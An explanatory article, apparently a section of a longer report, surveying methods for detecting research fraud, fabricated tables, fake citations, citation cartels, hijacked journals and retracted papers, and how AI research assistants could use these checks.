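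The fraudulent papers scored higher than the genuine ones by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 0.27). A standard deviation measures how much individual papers vary. Four of the five features differed in the expected direction, but the fraudulent papers were easier to read than the genuine ones, when they were expected to be harder. Markowitz suggests that paper mills may write in a simple, formulaic style.

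In the new data, fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives, and this accounted statistically for 86% of the difference in obfuscation. People who describe an experiment that never happened have fewer details to report, so their writing may be vague even if they aren't trying to hide anything. The new data fit this explanation better than the original study's proposal that fraudsters write obscurely to make their claims harder to check. However, the data are correlational, and counting adjectives is a crude way to measure detail.

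A real effect of 0.27 can still be nearly useless for judging a single paper. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 39% of fraudulent papers score below the average genuine paper. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would classify only about 55% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Markowitz got better results by letting a statistical model weigh the features separately. Its accuracy was 60.7% with the five features and 71.6% with more than 100 categories of words, but even with those categories it would have wrongly classified 32% of the genuine papers as fraudulent. The most accurate version used individual words and pairs of words and reached 75.6%. Markowitz concludes that none of these methods is accurate enough to identify future fraud.

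The BMJ classifier's accuracy was much higher, at 91%, but its test was easier. It could gain accuracy by recognising the style of a prestigious journal, which Markowitz prevented by comparing papers from the same journal and year. The BMJ model also looked for paper-mill papers, which share templates, whereas Markowitz's sample included any kind of data fraud. Testing the BMJ model on controls from the same journals as the mill papers would show how much of its advantage comes from the choice of controls.

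### Means that can't exist

Some checks look for numbers in a paper that contradict each other, without comparing it to other papers. One of the best known is the GRIM test, which *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) traces to a 2017 paper by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers. The test applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Suppose a paper reports that 23 people gave an average answer of 3.44. The sum of their answers must be a whole number, and 3.44 × 23 is 79.12. The nearest possible sums are 79 and 80:

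$$\frac{79}{23} = 3.43 \qquad \frac{80}{23} = 3.48$$

No set of 23 answers has an average that rounds to 3.44, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

When 23 people each give a whole-number answer, their average can end in only 23 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals. Someone who makes up an average therefore has a 23% chance of choosing a possible one, and the chance of doing so five times out of five is less than one in 1,000. The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 80 people, 80% of made-up averages pass, and with 100 or more they all do, unless the paper reports more decimals. The test also doesn't work for quantities such as blood levels, which needn't be whole numbers.

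A failed test proves an error, but not fraud. The author may have mistyped a digit, or five people may have skipped the question, since 18 answers totaling 62 do average 3.44. Investigators can ask for the raw data to find out. A pattern of failures is more suspicious than a single one. Related tools check reported measures of variability or recalculate p-values from a paper's other statistics. A careful forger can pass all of these tests by inventing a complete set of answers and using a computer to calculate the averages.

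### Reused images and wrong reagents

Paper mills reuse pictures of their supposed experiments, as the PNAS study's network of shared images suggests. According to Besançon, forgers often rotate, crop or otherwise alter the copies to avoid detection, and software such as ImageTwin can help find them.

Image-duplication software compares parts of images instead of whole files, so it can match a picture that has been rotated or cropped. A person still has to check each match, because an image can legitimately appear twice, for example when two figures share the same control experiment. A match can be very strong evidence of reuse, since two different samples will practically never produce the same random specks. But the software needs the original image for comparison, so it can miss fabrication when an image generator makes a new picture for every paper.

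Investigators can also check the materials a paper lists. Many cancer studies switch off a gene with a short genetic sequence and print that sequence in the methods section. Software can extract it and look it up in a genetic database. If the sequence belongs to a different gene, the experiment can't have worked as described. CNRS News reports that a tool of this kind flagged about 700 cancer papers published between 2014 and 2018, which other papers had cited more than 20,000 times. As with GRIM, an error may be an honest mistake. A forger can also evade the check by copying a correct sequence from a real study.

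### Fabricated tables

When a language model invents a results table, the numbers may be arithmetically consistent and still look unusual. Huang, Peng and Qu built TAB-AUDIT to detect such tables in natural language processing papers. They reasoned that a model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels but has more trouble imitating the irregular numbers that real experiments produce.

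They make two versions of each table, one with the numbers masked and one with only the digits. A second language model, which they call the observer, then measures how predictable each version is. The measure is *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the observer gave token *i* before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. TAB-AUDIT subtracts the perplexity of the labels from that of the digits. A large difference means the table has conventional labels but unusual numbers, which was more common in the fabricated papers.

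TAB-AUDIT also makes simpler measurements. Fabricated tables repeat values more often than real ones, show smoother trends and use fewer decimal places. In real tables, one number is more often the difference between two others, because researchers report how much they improved on earlier results. The system takes the median of each measurement across all tables in a paper. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, turns these medians into a score.

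Huang and colleagues trained and tested the system on 1,012 human-written papers and 976 fabricated by GPT-4o, then tested it on 203 other human-written papers and 197 fabricated by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not used in training. The first column of results shows the probability that a random fabricated paper scores higher than a random human-written one. The second shows how many fabricated papers the system caught at a cutoff meant to flag 5% of the human-written ones.

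| Papers fabricated by | Fabricated paper scores higher | Fabricated papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 21.8% |

The first column suggests that the system did fairly well with the newer model, but the second matters more to an editor who can tolerate few false accusations. By that measure, the system went from catching nearly all the fabricated papers to catching just over one in five. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, and a detector trained on GPT-4o would probably do no better with those. Training it on newer fakes might restore its accuracy until the next model appears.

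People don't seem to be a good substitute. Three computer science doctoral students tried to tell 25 fabricated tables from 25 real ones and scored 66% on the measure in the first column. With so few participants, this is only a rough indication.

All the fake papers in the experiment came from language models and all the real ones from people, so we also don't know whether the system would catch a person who makes up numbers, or wrongly flag an AI system that ran real experiments and reported them accurately. And because the system uses the median, if only one of a paper's five tables is invented, the four real ones will largely determine the score.

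## How do investigators detect faked citations, references and journals?

Investigators check a paper's citations, references and journal against records in citation databases, library catalogues and domain registries, because a forger usually can't alter those records.

### Citation cartels among journals

Journals in a small field cite one another heavily for good reasons, so investigators looking for a citation cartel must estimate how many citations the subject matter explains and look for an excess. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda built an algorithm for this, CIDRE ("citation donors and recipients"), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (2020). They ran it on yearly citation networks of 48,821 journals, counting only citations within the impact factor's two-year window.

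CIDRE first works out how many citations journal *i* would give journal *j* under ordinary conditions. A statistical model sorts the journals into blocks, which roughly match research fields, according to who cites whom. The expected number is then

$$\lambda_{ij} = s_i^{\text{out}} \times \frac{\Lambda_{g_i g_j}}{S_{g_i}^{\text{out}}} \times \frac{s_j^{\text{in}}}{S_{g_j}^{\text{in}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{out}}$ is the number of citations journal *i* gives and $s_j^{\text{in}}$ is the number journal *j* receives. $S_{g_i}^{\text{out}}$ and $S_{g_j}^{\text{in}}$ are the same totals for their blocks, and $\Lambda_{g_i g_j}$ is the number of citations from *i*'s block to *j*'s. Under this formula, *i* divides its citations among fields in the same proportions as its field does, and *j* receives a share proportional to its size.

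Next, CIDRE tests whether the actual number, $W_{ij}$, is too high. It uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies by chance, to find the probability of at least that many citations:

$$p_{ij} = 1 - \sum_{w=0}^{W_{ij}-1} \frac{\lambda_{ij}^{w} e^{-\lambda_{ij}}}{w!}$$

An expected number below one counts as one, so a single citation between two tiny journals doesn't look suspicious. As in the study of PLOS ONE editors, the cutoff accounts for the large number of tests, and here it keeps the expected share of false alarms at 1%. The method also requires that more than half of all *i*'s citations to *j* go to papers from the last two years.

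CIDRE then scores each journal within a group *U*. The donor score is the share of its outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other members, and the recipient score is the same share of its incoming citations:

$$\text{donor score} = \frac{\sum_j E_{ij}}{s_i^{\text{out}}} \qquad \text{recipient score} = \frac{\sum_j E_{ji}}{s_i^{\text{in}}}$$

$E_{ij}$ is the number of citations from *i* to *j* if that link is excessive and 0 otherwise, and each sum covers the other journals in *U*. *U* starts with every journal. CIDRE removes journals whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats this until no more journals are removed. The remaining journals form separate connected groups, and CIDRE reports the groups with at least 50 citations among their members.

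Suppose four journals, A to D, belong to a field whose journals give and receive 10,000 citations, 8,000 of them within the field. Each of the four gives 250 citations and receives 200. The expected number from any one of them to any other is

$$250 \times \frac{8{,}000}{10{,}000} \times \frac{200}{10{,}000} = 4$$

A cites C six times. Chance would produce six or more citations about 21% of the time, so CIDRE excludes this link. But A also cites B 60 times, B cites A 50 times, and C cites A and D 20 times each. Even 20 citations would occur by chance only about once in 100 million times. The table shows how the donor and recipient scores change.

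| Journal | At the start | After D's removal | After C's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| C | 0.16 / 0 | 0.08 / 0 | – |
| D | 0 / 0.10 | – | – |

C only just clears the threshold at first, and half of its excessive citations go to D. Once D is removed, C's donor score drops to 0.08, so C is removed too. A and B remain, with 110 citations between them.

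CIDRE adds up a journal's links, so it can also detect cartels that spread their citations thinly. In the four-journal cartel described earlier, each of a journal's three partners supplied only 12.5% of its citations. If the individual links count as excessive, CIDRE adds them up to 37.5%, which is well above the threshold.

CIDRE found 184 groups of journals between 2010 and 2019, with an average of four journals each. Kojaku and colleagues compared them with the 22 groups of journals that Clarivate's Journal Citation Reports had suspended for exchanging citations. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, including 11 in or before the year they were suspended. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none. CIDRE missed some groups because of missing data. When the team restored two retracted papers that the database had left out, CIDRE found another suspended group.

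This test is a little generous, because the team chose the 15% threshold after seeing that every suspended recipient had received at least that share from its donors. It also can't show how many of the other groups are cartels. One group's citation pattern could have arisen without anyone planning it. The group includes the *Keats-Shelley Journal*, which publishes an annual bibliography of its field. The bibliography for 2015 gave 119 citations to seven other literature journals, whose impact factors would have been at least 57% lower without them.

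In another group, two surgery journals required authors to cite a third journal's guideline on writing case reports. The guideline received 483 citations from the two journals in 2019, which raised the third journal's impact factor considerably. Its author was an editor of both the third journal and one of the other two, and a new version came out just as the old one left the two-year window for impact factors. This group is harder to judge because the guideline may well be useful, and citation counts alone don't show why the journals required it.

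### Citation cartels among authors

Networks of authors are much larger than networks of journals, so checking every suspicious group by hand is less practical. In *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers suggestive of author-centric reference list manipulation*, Wren and Georgescu (2022) instead looked at how often a single paper cites the same person. Among 20,803 highly published authors, these counts, excluding self-citations, came close to Zipf's law, in which high counts are much rarer than low ones, so authors who deviate from this pattern stand out. Up to about 16% of them may have been involved in manipulating reference lists to some degree, according to the summary in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* by Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026). But someone who dominates a small specialty might also stand out without any manipulation.

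Other methods judge individual citations. Erdoğan and colleagues describe one that randomly deletes citations from a network and tries to predict them from the rest. It treats citations it can't reliably predict as suspicious, though a novel link between two distant fields would presumably be hard to predict too. *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (2022) introduced GLAD, which also considers the text around a citation. GLAD beat older methods in tests on simulated anomalies, but people who sell citations may be better at hiding theirs.

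Erdoğan's team started with the services that sell citations. A team member had found a nonsensical paper that falsely listed them as an author. The paper led the team to five accounts that seemed to belong to such services on ResearchGate, a site where researchers can upload papers without review. The team collected 2,988 papers from these accounts and searched them for identical reference lists, which independent authors should almost never produce. They found 240 groups of papers with matching lists. One researcher had received 22 of their 27 citations from papers in these groups, and another had received 224 of 436.

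For comparison, the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers. It found 309 groups, but most were small and large ones were much rarer. The ResearchGate data covered only about a quarter of the references and citations, so some lists may look identical because the entries that differ are missing. Being cited in a group doesn't prove that a researcher paid, because the sellers seem to include other people's papers to make the lists look natural.

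### Checking whether a reference exists

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes CiteVerifier, an open-source reference checker. Software first splits each reference into title, authors, venue and year. CiteVerifier then searches for the title in its own earlier results, the computer science catalogue DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the open web. If nothing matches, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first split was wrong, and the search restarts. A checker for medicine could use PubMed in the same way, while Crossref and OpenAlex cover all fields.

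Titles rarely match letter for letter, because of typing errors and words hyphenated across lines. CiteVerifier therefore counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, a measure called the Levenshtein distance. The usual way to turn this into a score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer title}}$$

CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its best match scores above 0.9 for similarity, so a 60-character title with three wrong letters would pass with a score of 0.95. In published papers, 0.4% of references scored at or below the cutoff, compared with 50.3% of references generated by language models.

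A citation to a real paper can still fail a title-matching check if it gives the wrong title. Sixteen conference papers cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title that ends in "under data shift". The actual title lacks those words and contains two others, so the match would score only about 0.6. The error probably began with the reviewing website OpenReview, whose "cite" button produced the wrong title.

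Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The tool CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 assistants reviewed over about a month. Only 739 of these (29%) were invalid, so the tool's flags were unreliable without manual review. Of the invalid citations, 136 had wrong details and 603 were untraceable. Of the other flagged citations, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

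The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025 from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. The rate was already close to 0.9% before ChatGPT existed, so an invalid reference alone is weak evidence that an author used AI.

The audit may have missed many invalid references. The team checked 400 references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found no errors, but a sample that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time even if 0.75% of the accepted references were invalid. That rate would mean more than 16,000 missed references, over 20 times as many as the audit found. CiteVerifier also accepts real titles with invented authors, because it compares only titles.

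The team used the same tool to test 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, asking each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references was 14% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Hunyuan-A13B. The share rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Turning on web search had no consistent effect, but Xu and colleagues warn that the setting they used may not have activated the companies' full search tools, so the rates don't apply to current assistants that search properly.

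Xu and colleagues also asked the models to judge 100 references, half of them valid. The average accuracy was 38%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so something must have misled the models. The invalid references may have included near misses such as the AugMix title, which resemble famous papers, and some of the valid ones may have been obscure.

### Stricter checks and false alarms

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker that accepts a reference only if its title, authors, venue, year and identifier all agree with the record it finds. The title must match strictly, but the checker allows for different ways of writing a name and for the change of venue and year when a journal publishes a preprint.

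They tested it on references they had altered, for example by changing a keyword in the title or adding an author, and on naturally occurring errors in manuscripts. Each test also included genuine references. The table compares their system with three general-purpose models and GPTZero, a commercial checker.

| Checker | Altered references caught | Genuine references flagged | Natural errors caught | Genuine references flagged |
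|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues' own system and Gemini 3 Pro performed consistently across the two tests. GPT-5.2 did not, although the team describes the tests' results as strongly consistent. It flagged no genuine references in the first test but almost half in the second, so someone who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt its flags. The team found that general-purpose models don't reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the errors.

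Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, a list of 40 genuine references would produce two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, only about one such list in eight would produce none. An editor could use the system to decide which references to look up, but not to reject papers automatically.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) sorts reference errors into 12 types in three classes, because the right response depends on which field is wrong and whether anyone can verify the error. It provides 2,450 artificial test cases and 957 real ones, most of them from submissions that ICLR 2026 had queued for rejection without review. An editor using these types could ask for a correction when only the year is wrong and for an explanation when the cited paper doesn't exist.

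### Dead and invented links

Research agents usually cite web addresses, which software can check by trying to open them. If a page doesn't open, it may have disappeared, or the address may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classifies a dead link as stale if the archive has any copy of the page and hallucinated if it has none.

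In reports on 100 research questions, 18.5% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research were dead, and 13.3% were both dead and missing from the archive. For OpenAI's research agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. Together, the two agents had a higher rate of dead, unarchived links than eight ordinary models with web search (10.7% against 4.8%). But most of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models, so the figures don't show that research agents in general invent more links.

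Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds. That is doubtful, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web, and their method counts a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before the archive saved it.

The team gave three models a small tool that checks links while they write. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but most of those in a sample worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, which left 7.5% of its links dead.

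### Real papers that don't support the claim

None of these tools tests whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. The *Cureus* paper's reference to the bixonimania preprint would have passed them all while the preprint was online, because the title, authors and link were correct. AuthorityBench's citation of a protein paper for a fact about photosynthesis would also have passed. Conversely, the papers that cite AugMix under the wrong title may describe its findings accurately.

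To check whether a cited paper supports a claim, someone has to obtain the paper, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. For instance, a paper that reports an effect in mice doesn't support a claim about patients. Checking support takes much longer than searching for a title, and many papers are behind a paywall. Authors don't always do this check themselves. In Xu's survey, 13 of 75 researchers who use AI said they had cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

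### Hijacked journals

A hijacked journal displays the title and ISSN of a real one, so Anna Abalkina's Hijacked Journal Checker lists the web addresses of the fakes. She finds them mainly by comparing archives. Hijackers copy old papers from one another, so the same article under two journal titles is a strong warning sign. According to Retraction Watch, this method had exposed more than 60 fake sites before the list began. Abalkina also looks for identical page designs, a sudden jump in the number of indexed papers, and citations from unrelated fields.

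Readers can do some of these checks themselves, as Abalkina explained to Retraction Watch. Public WHOIS records show a web domain's registration date and whether its owner is anonymous. A journal that claims decades of history on a domain registered last year deserves suspicion, although a real journal may have moved to a new domain. Real DOIs start with 10, but some hijacked journals print invented ones that start with 16 or 20.

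Users of the list have to match the exact web address, because matching only the title would also flag the real journal. The *Seybold Journal* has had five clones. The list keeps entries for websites that have shut down, so a reader who finds an old reference can still learn what happened. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) reports that many hijackers remove their sites after detection, and often the Internet Archive has no copy. In some cases Abalkina can't find the original journal and can say only that a site is very likely a hijacker's.

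### Questionable journals

Investigators can check for questionable journals using lists of suspected titles, but the lists disagree. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) compared nine such lists with the references in 167,727 papers posted on arXiv in 2025. It also checked whether other evidence would have led the study's software to call the matched journals predatory. Other evidence supported 98% of the references matched by one list and none of those matched by three small ones. Algeria's national list produced the most matches, 80% of which had no such support. A national list may include local journals that the others miss, so the lack of support doesn't prove it wrong.

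Matching by name causes further errors. In at least 19.6% of the references that Florath's software first labelled predatory, the ISSN belonged to a different journal from the one that triggered the label. Comparing ISSNs prevents confusion between similar titles, but it doesn't help with hijacked journals, which copy the ISSN too.

Lists also take volunteers a long time to compile. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) describes a classifier that Daniel Acuña and colleagues presented in *Science Advances*, meant to speed this up. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals and 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. It examines a journal's website, editorial board and publication data. Questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles, and their authors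 tended to list more affiliations and cite themselves more.

The team then applied the classifier to 15,191 open-access journals. It flagged 1,437, of which 345 were false alarms, and missed about 1,780 questionable ones, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* (2025). So 76% of its flags were right, but it found only 38% of the questionable journals. These figures are estimates, because human experts reviewed only a subset of the flagged journals. Florath gives the false-positive rate as about 24%, but that is the share of flags that were wrong. The classifier flagged only about 3% of legitimate journals.

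The signs the tool uses could count against honest journals with little money. Grammatical errors on a website and a low average h-index are common where few people write in English or a field is small. Jennifer Byrne, who also worked on the cancer-paper classifier, thinks the large number of signs makes the tool harder to fool. She worries more about problematic journals from reputable publishers, according to Lius in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*. Acuña, who founded a company that sells research-integrity software, wants people to make the final decision.

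### Retraction records

Journals announce retractions on their own websites, so a system that checks for them needs a central record. The Retraction Watch Database collects these notices. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and offers it as a free file, which Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to. Publishers can also report retractions directly to Crossref, but they don't always do so.

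Each entry in the file gives the DOIs and dates of the original paper and the notice, and the reasons for the notice. A system can look for a reference's DOI among those of the original papers. It must also check the type of notice, because the database includes corrections, expressions of concern and reinstated papers. Or it can request Crossref's record for a single DOI, which lists later notices about that paper. If a reference has no DOI, the system has to find the paper by its title and may get the same near misses as a reference checker.

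Finding no notice may only mean that the journal hasn't acted yet. The TIGIT paper stood for about nine years and the *Cureus* paper for 16 months. In November 2026, Retraction Watch noted that retractions of old papers were increasing. A week later, it noted that an academy was urging faster retractions.

The average delay before retraction understates the problem because it covers only papers already retracted. For papers published in 2025, any delay observed so far is shorter than two years. If journals eventually retract a quarter of paper-mill products, as Richardson and colleagues estimate, even a flawless search of retraction records will miss the other three quarters. If half of those retractions take more than three years, the search will catch only one in eight paper-mill products three years after publication.

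## Which detection methods work on retrieved documents and prompts?

Investigators can spend weeks on a suspicious paper and ask its authors for the raw data, but an AI assistant has to answer within seconds or minutes, often from only a title, an abstract and a web address. The table compares how the main detection methods would work within these limits. The speeds are rough estimates for one document.

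| Method | What it needs | Does an assistant have it when it answers? | Speed | What it misses | How a forger could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction lookup | DOI or exact title | Usually for papers, often not for pasted text | Under a second | Fakes that no journal has retracted | Circulate copies without a DOI |
| Lists of questionable and hijacked journals | ISSN and web address | Usually | Under a second | New or unreported journals | Open a new website |
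| Reference check | Reference list and several catalogues | Only with the full text | Seconds to minutes | Real papers that don't support the claim | Cite real papers |
| Tortured phrases | Full text, or at least the abstract | Often | Under a second | Text from language models | Paraphrase with a language model |
| Text classifier | Title and abstract | Usually | About a second | Templates missing from its training data | Change templates |
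| Arithmetic checks | Averages and sample sizes | Only with the full text | Seconds | Invented data that are consistent | Calculate the averages from invented data |
| Image matching | Figures and an archive of earlier figures | Rarely | Minutes, plus a human check | New images | Generate an image for each paper |
| Cartel detection | The citation network | Only as a score computed earlier | Hours in advance, then under a second | New papers without citations | Spread citations over more partners |
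| Checks on editors and reviewers | Journals' records of who handled each paper | Rarely | Hours in advance, then under a second | Fakes that got past honest editors | Use many different editors |
| Provenance tagging | The agent's own search history | Yes | Almost no delay | Fakes that turn up in the first search | Use a second website |

### Retraction lookups

Looking up retractions transfers best to retrieved documents and prompts, because the assistant needs only a DOI, the Retraction Watch file is free, and the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

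The search assistant Consensus shows how much a lookup can help. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on retracted papers, of which there were 21, according to beSpacific. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When retested on the same papers that August, it cited only 5. Other changes to the product may have contributed, but the new data is the obvious explanation for such a large drop. The remaining 5 suggest that even several sources combined leave gaps.

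Without a lookup, an assistant may know about a retraction only if other people have written about it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Tay compared how Ai2 ScholarQA handled a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. The famous paper, which Tay had used in a first test in June 2025, was about mentorship in science. The tool described the criticism of that paper and its retraction. The obscure paper had analytical errors, and its journal withdrew it in 2021 with little publicity. The tool summarised it without a warning. Tay suspects the tool learned of the first retraction from other articles that discussed it.

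Another tool, Undermind, missed the famous retraction but caught the obscure one, because only its record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Google's research agents caught both by searching the general web, where they could find Retraction Watch's post about the obscure paper. Two papers are too few to estimate error rates, and the tools have probably changed since 2025.

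A record that correctly marks a paper as retracted doesn't help readers if the assistant omits the warning. Tay found that two assistants, from scite and Primo, retrieved records that showed a retraction but summarised the papers without mentioning it. Tay therefore recommends excluding retracted papers by default. If a user needs one, for instance to study its history, ordinary software should add the word "retracted" to the citation, and the model should receive the retraction notice.

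Leaving out retracted papers isn't enough for every question. Labenbacher and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, a medical tool for health professionals, on the retracted papers in their study that it covered. It did well on overviews of a topic but poorly at identifying retracted papers. A tool could get these results if it filtered out retracted papers but couldn't tell a user that a particular paper had been retracted.

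Some tools show the warning directly to a person. Covidence, software for systematic reviews, marks papers that have a retraction, an expression of concern or a link to a problematic journal, and updates this information every 12 hours. Elicit adds papers from two of its main sources to its reports weekly. Journals can take years to retract a paper, so these differences matter little.

### Text classifiers and false alarms

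A text classifier can run on nearly everything an academic search returns. The cancer-paper classifier in The BMJ needs only a title and an abstract and is small enough to score them quickly, but many of its alarms would be false.

Scancar and colleagues report that the classifier caught 87% of paper-mill papers. It correctly cleared 96% of the genuine papers in one test and 99% in the other. Suppose an assistant screens 10,000 cancer papers, of which 2% are fake. The classifier catches 174 of the 200 fakes. If it clears 96% of the 9,800 genuine papers, it also flags 392 of those, so the share of alarms that are correct is

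$$\frac{174}{174 + 392} = 31\%$$

If 1,000 of 10,000 papers are fake, the detector flags 870 of the fakes and 360 of the 9,000 genuine papers, so 71% of the papers it flags are fake. The next table also shows the results for the higher specificity.

| Share of documents that are fake | Correct alarms if it clears 96% of genuine papers | Correct alarms if it clears 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 64% |
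| 10% | 71% | 91% |

So the same classifier could be wrong in two thirds of its alarms or in fewer than one in ten. Nobody knows which cell applies to an assistant. Fakes may be more or less common among the documents it retrieves than in the literature, especially if forgers design pages to rank well in searches. The classifier may also do worse on ordinary papers than on the controls in these tests.

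If 2% of papers are fake, a research agent that reads 50 will encounter one fake on average. At the lower specificity, the classifier would also flag about two genuine papers. Discarding every flagged paper would therefore lose about two genuine papers for each fake removed. The agent would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look for independent evidence.

The classifier also covers only part of what an assistant retrieves. Scancar and colleagues excluded literature reviews and clinical trials because they expect paper mills to use different templates for them, which would require separate classifiers. An assistant that answers questions about physics or engineering would need still more. Each classifier would have to be updated as new ways of writing fakes appear. TAB-AUDIT, for example, dropped from 93% to 22% on papers from a newer model.

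Checks for specific errors have the opposite weakness. Two tortured phrases or several impossible averages would justify warning the user, but a recent paper without them is hardly more likely to be genuine. Arithmetic checks also need the paper's tables and methods section, which an assistant may not have. Elicit, for example, works from the title and abstract when it can't get the full text.

### Reference checks

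A reference checker can have a very low error rate for each reference and still flag many sound papers. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of genuine references and its errors are independent. The chance that all 40 references in a genuine paper pass is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

The checker would flag a third of papers whose 40 references are all genuine. Naddaf and Quill's sample suggests that about 16 of every 1,000 publications cite something that doesn't exist. Even if the checker caught all 16, it would also flag about 325 of the other 984, so fewer than 5% of the flagged papers would have a fabricated reference.

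Requiring two flagged references to raise an alarm would reduce the share of genuine papers with an alarm from 33% to 6%. However, the checker would then miss most papers with one fabricated reference, and in the Lancet audit nine in ten affected papers had only one or two. If one flag were still enough to raise an alarm, the checker could wrongly flag only about one reference in 4,000 to limit alarms to 1% of genuine papers.

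Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A paper that cites local reports or books in several languages may have many references that catalogues don't cover, while one that cites only famous journals may have none. This clustering would lower the share of papers with a false alarm, but the same authors would get false alarms repeatedly.

An assistant can avoid many false alarms by checking only the references it is about to use. An answer with five genuine references would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the assistant can't find a reference, it could search again or tell the user. The check is also most useful here, because it catches references the assistant itself has made up.

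### Citation networks and journal quality

An assistant can't detect a citation cartel from a document alone. Detection methods such as CIDRE compare citations among tens of thousands of journals. Someone has to run the calculation in advance and label journals or authors with the results, so that the assistant can look them up when it retrieves a paper.

Such a score is little help in judging a new paper, which has no citations yet. Its authors may not know that the journal's editors have an arrangement with another journal, and its data could be sound. The score is more useful for deciding how much weight to give a high impact factor or citation count.

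Academic search tools already give weight to citation counts, mostly in the paper's favour. According to SMU Libraries, Consensus takes the 1,500 best matches for a query and reorders them partly by citation count, recency and journal reputation. Keenious, a tool that recommends research papers, also ranks frequently cited papers higher. Elicit lets users filter by journal rank, up to the top quarter (Q1), based on the number and quality of citations a journal receives. Its help centre still lists a journal-quality filter.

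These are sensible ways to sort millions of papers, since good work tends to collect citations. But cartels and citation sellers inflate the same numbers, and paper mills advertise places in "Scopus Q1" journals. A user who filters for Q1 excludes many poor journals but keeps some of those for which mills charge the most. Bought citations could also move a paper into the small group that an assistant reads. Consensus, for example, summarises at most 10 papers in its quickest mode, according to SMU Libraries.

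Keenious counts only citations from its own curated index, which should exclude many of the easiest to fake, such as those from preprints uploaded in bulk. A tool could also ignore the excessive citations that CIDRE identifies, without penalising every paper in a journal.

Ranking also can't replace judging the study itself. Elicit says it can offer only "imperfect heuristics" about which papers to trust, including citation count, journal, sample size and criticism from later papers. It also says it summarises a bad study the same way as a good one.

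Records of editors and reviewers would be more informative about individual papers, but publishers keep most of them private. An assistant could use an analysis like the one done on PLOS ONE's editors only if more journals named their editors. Even then, some of the papers handled by a suspect editor would be honest.

### Provenance tagging

Most of these methods examine a document on its own. Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues proposed in November 2026, instead looks at how the agent found it.

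If the agent searches for a term that only one website has mentioned so far, the software labels the pages it finds as coming from a single source. The agent isn't allowed to base its conclusion on those pages alone. A search for an invented term returns pages that mention it, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the term matters.

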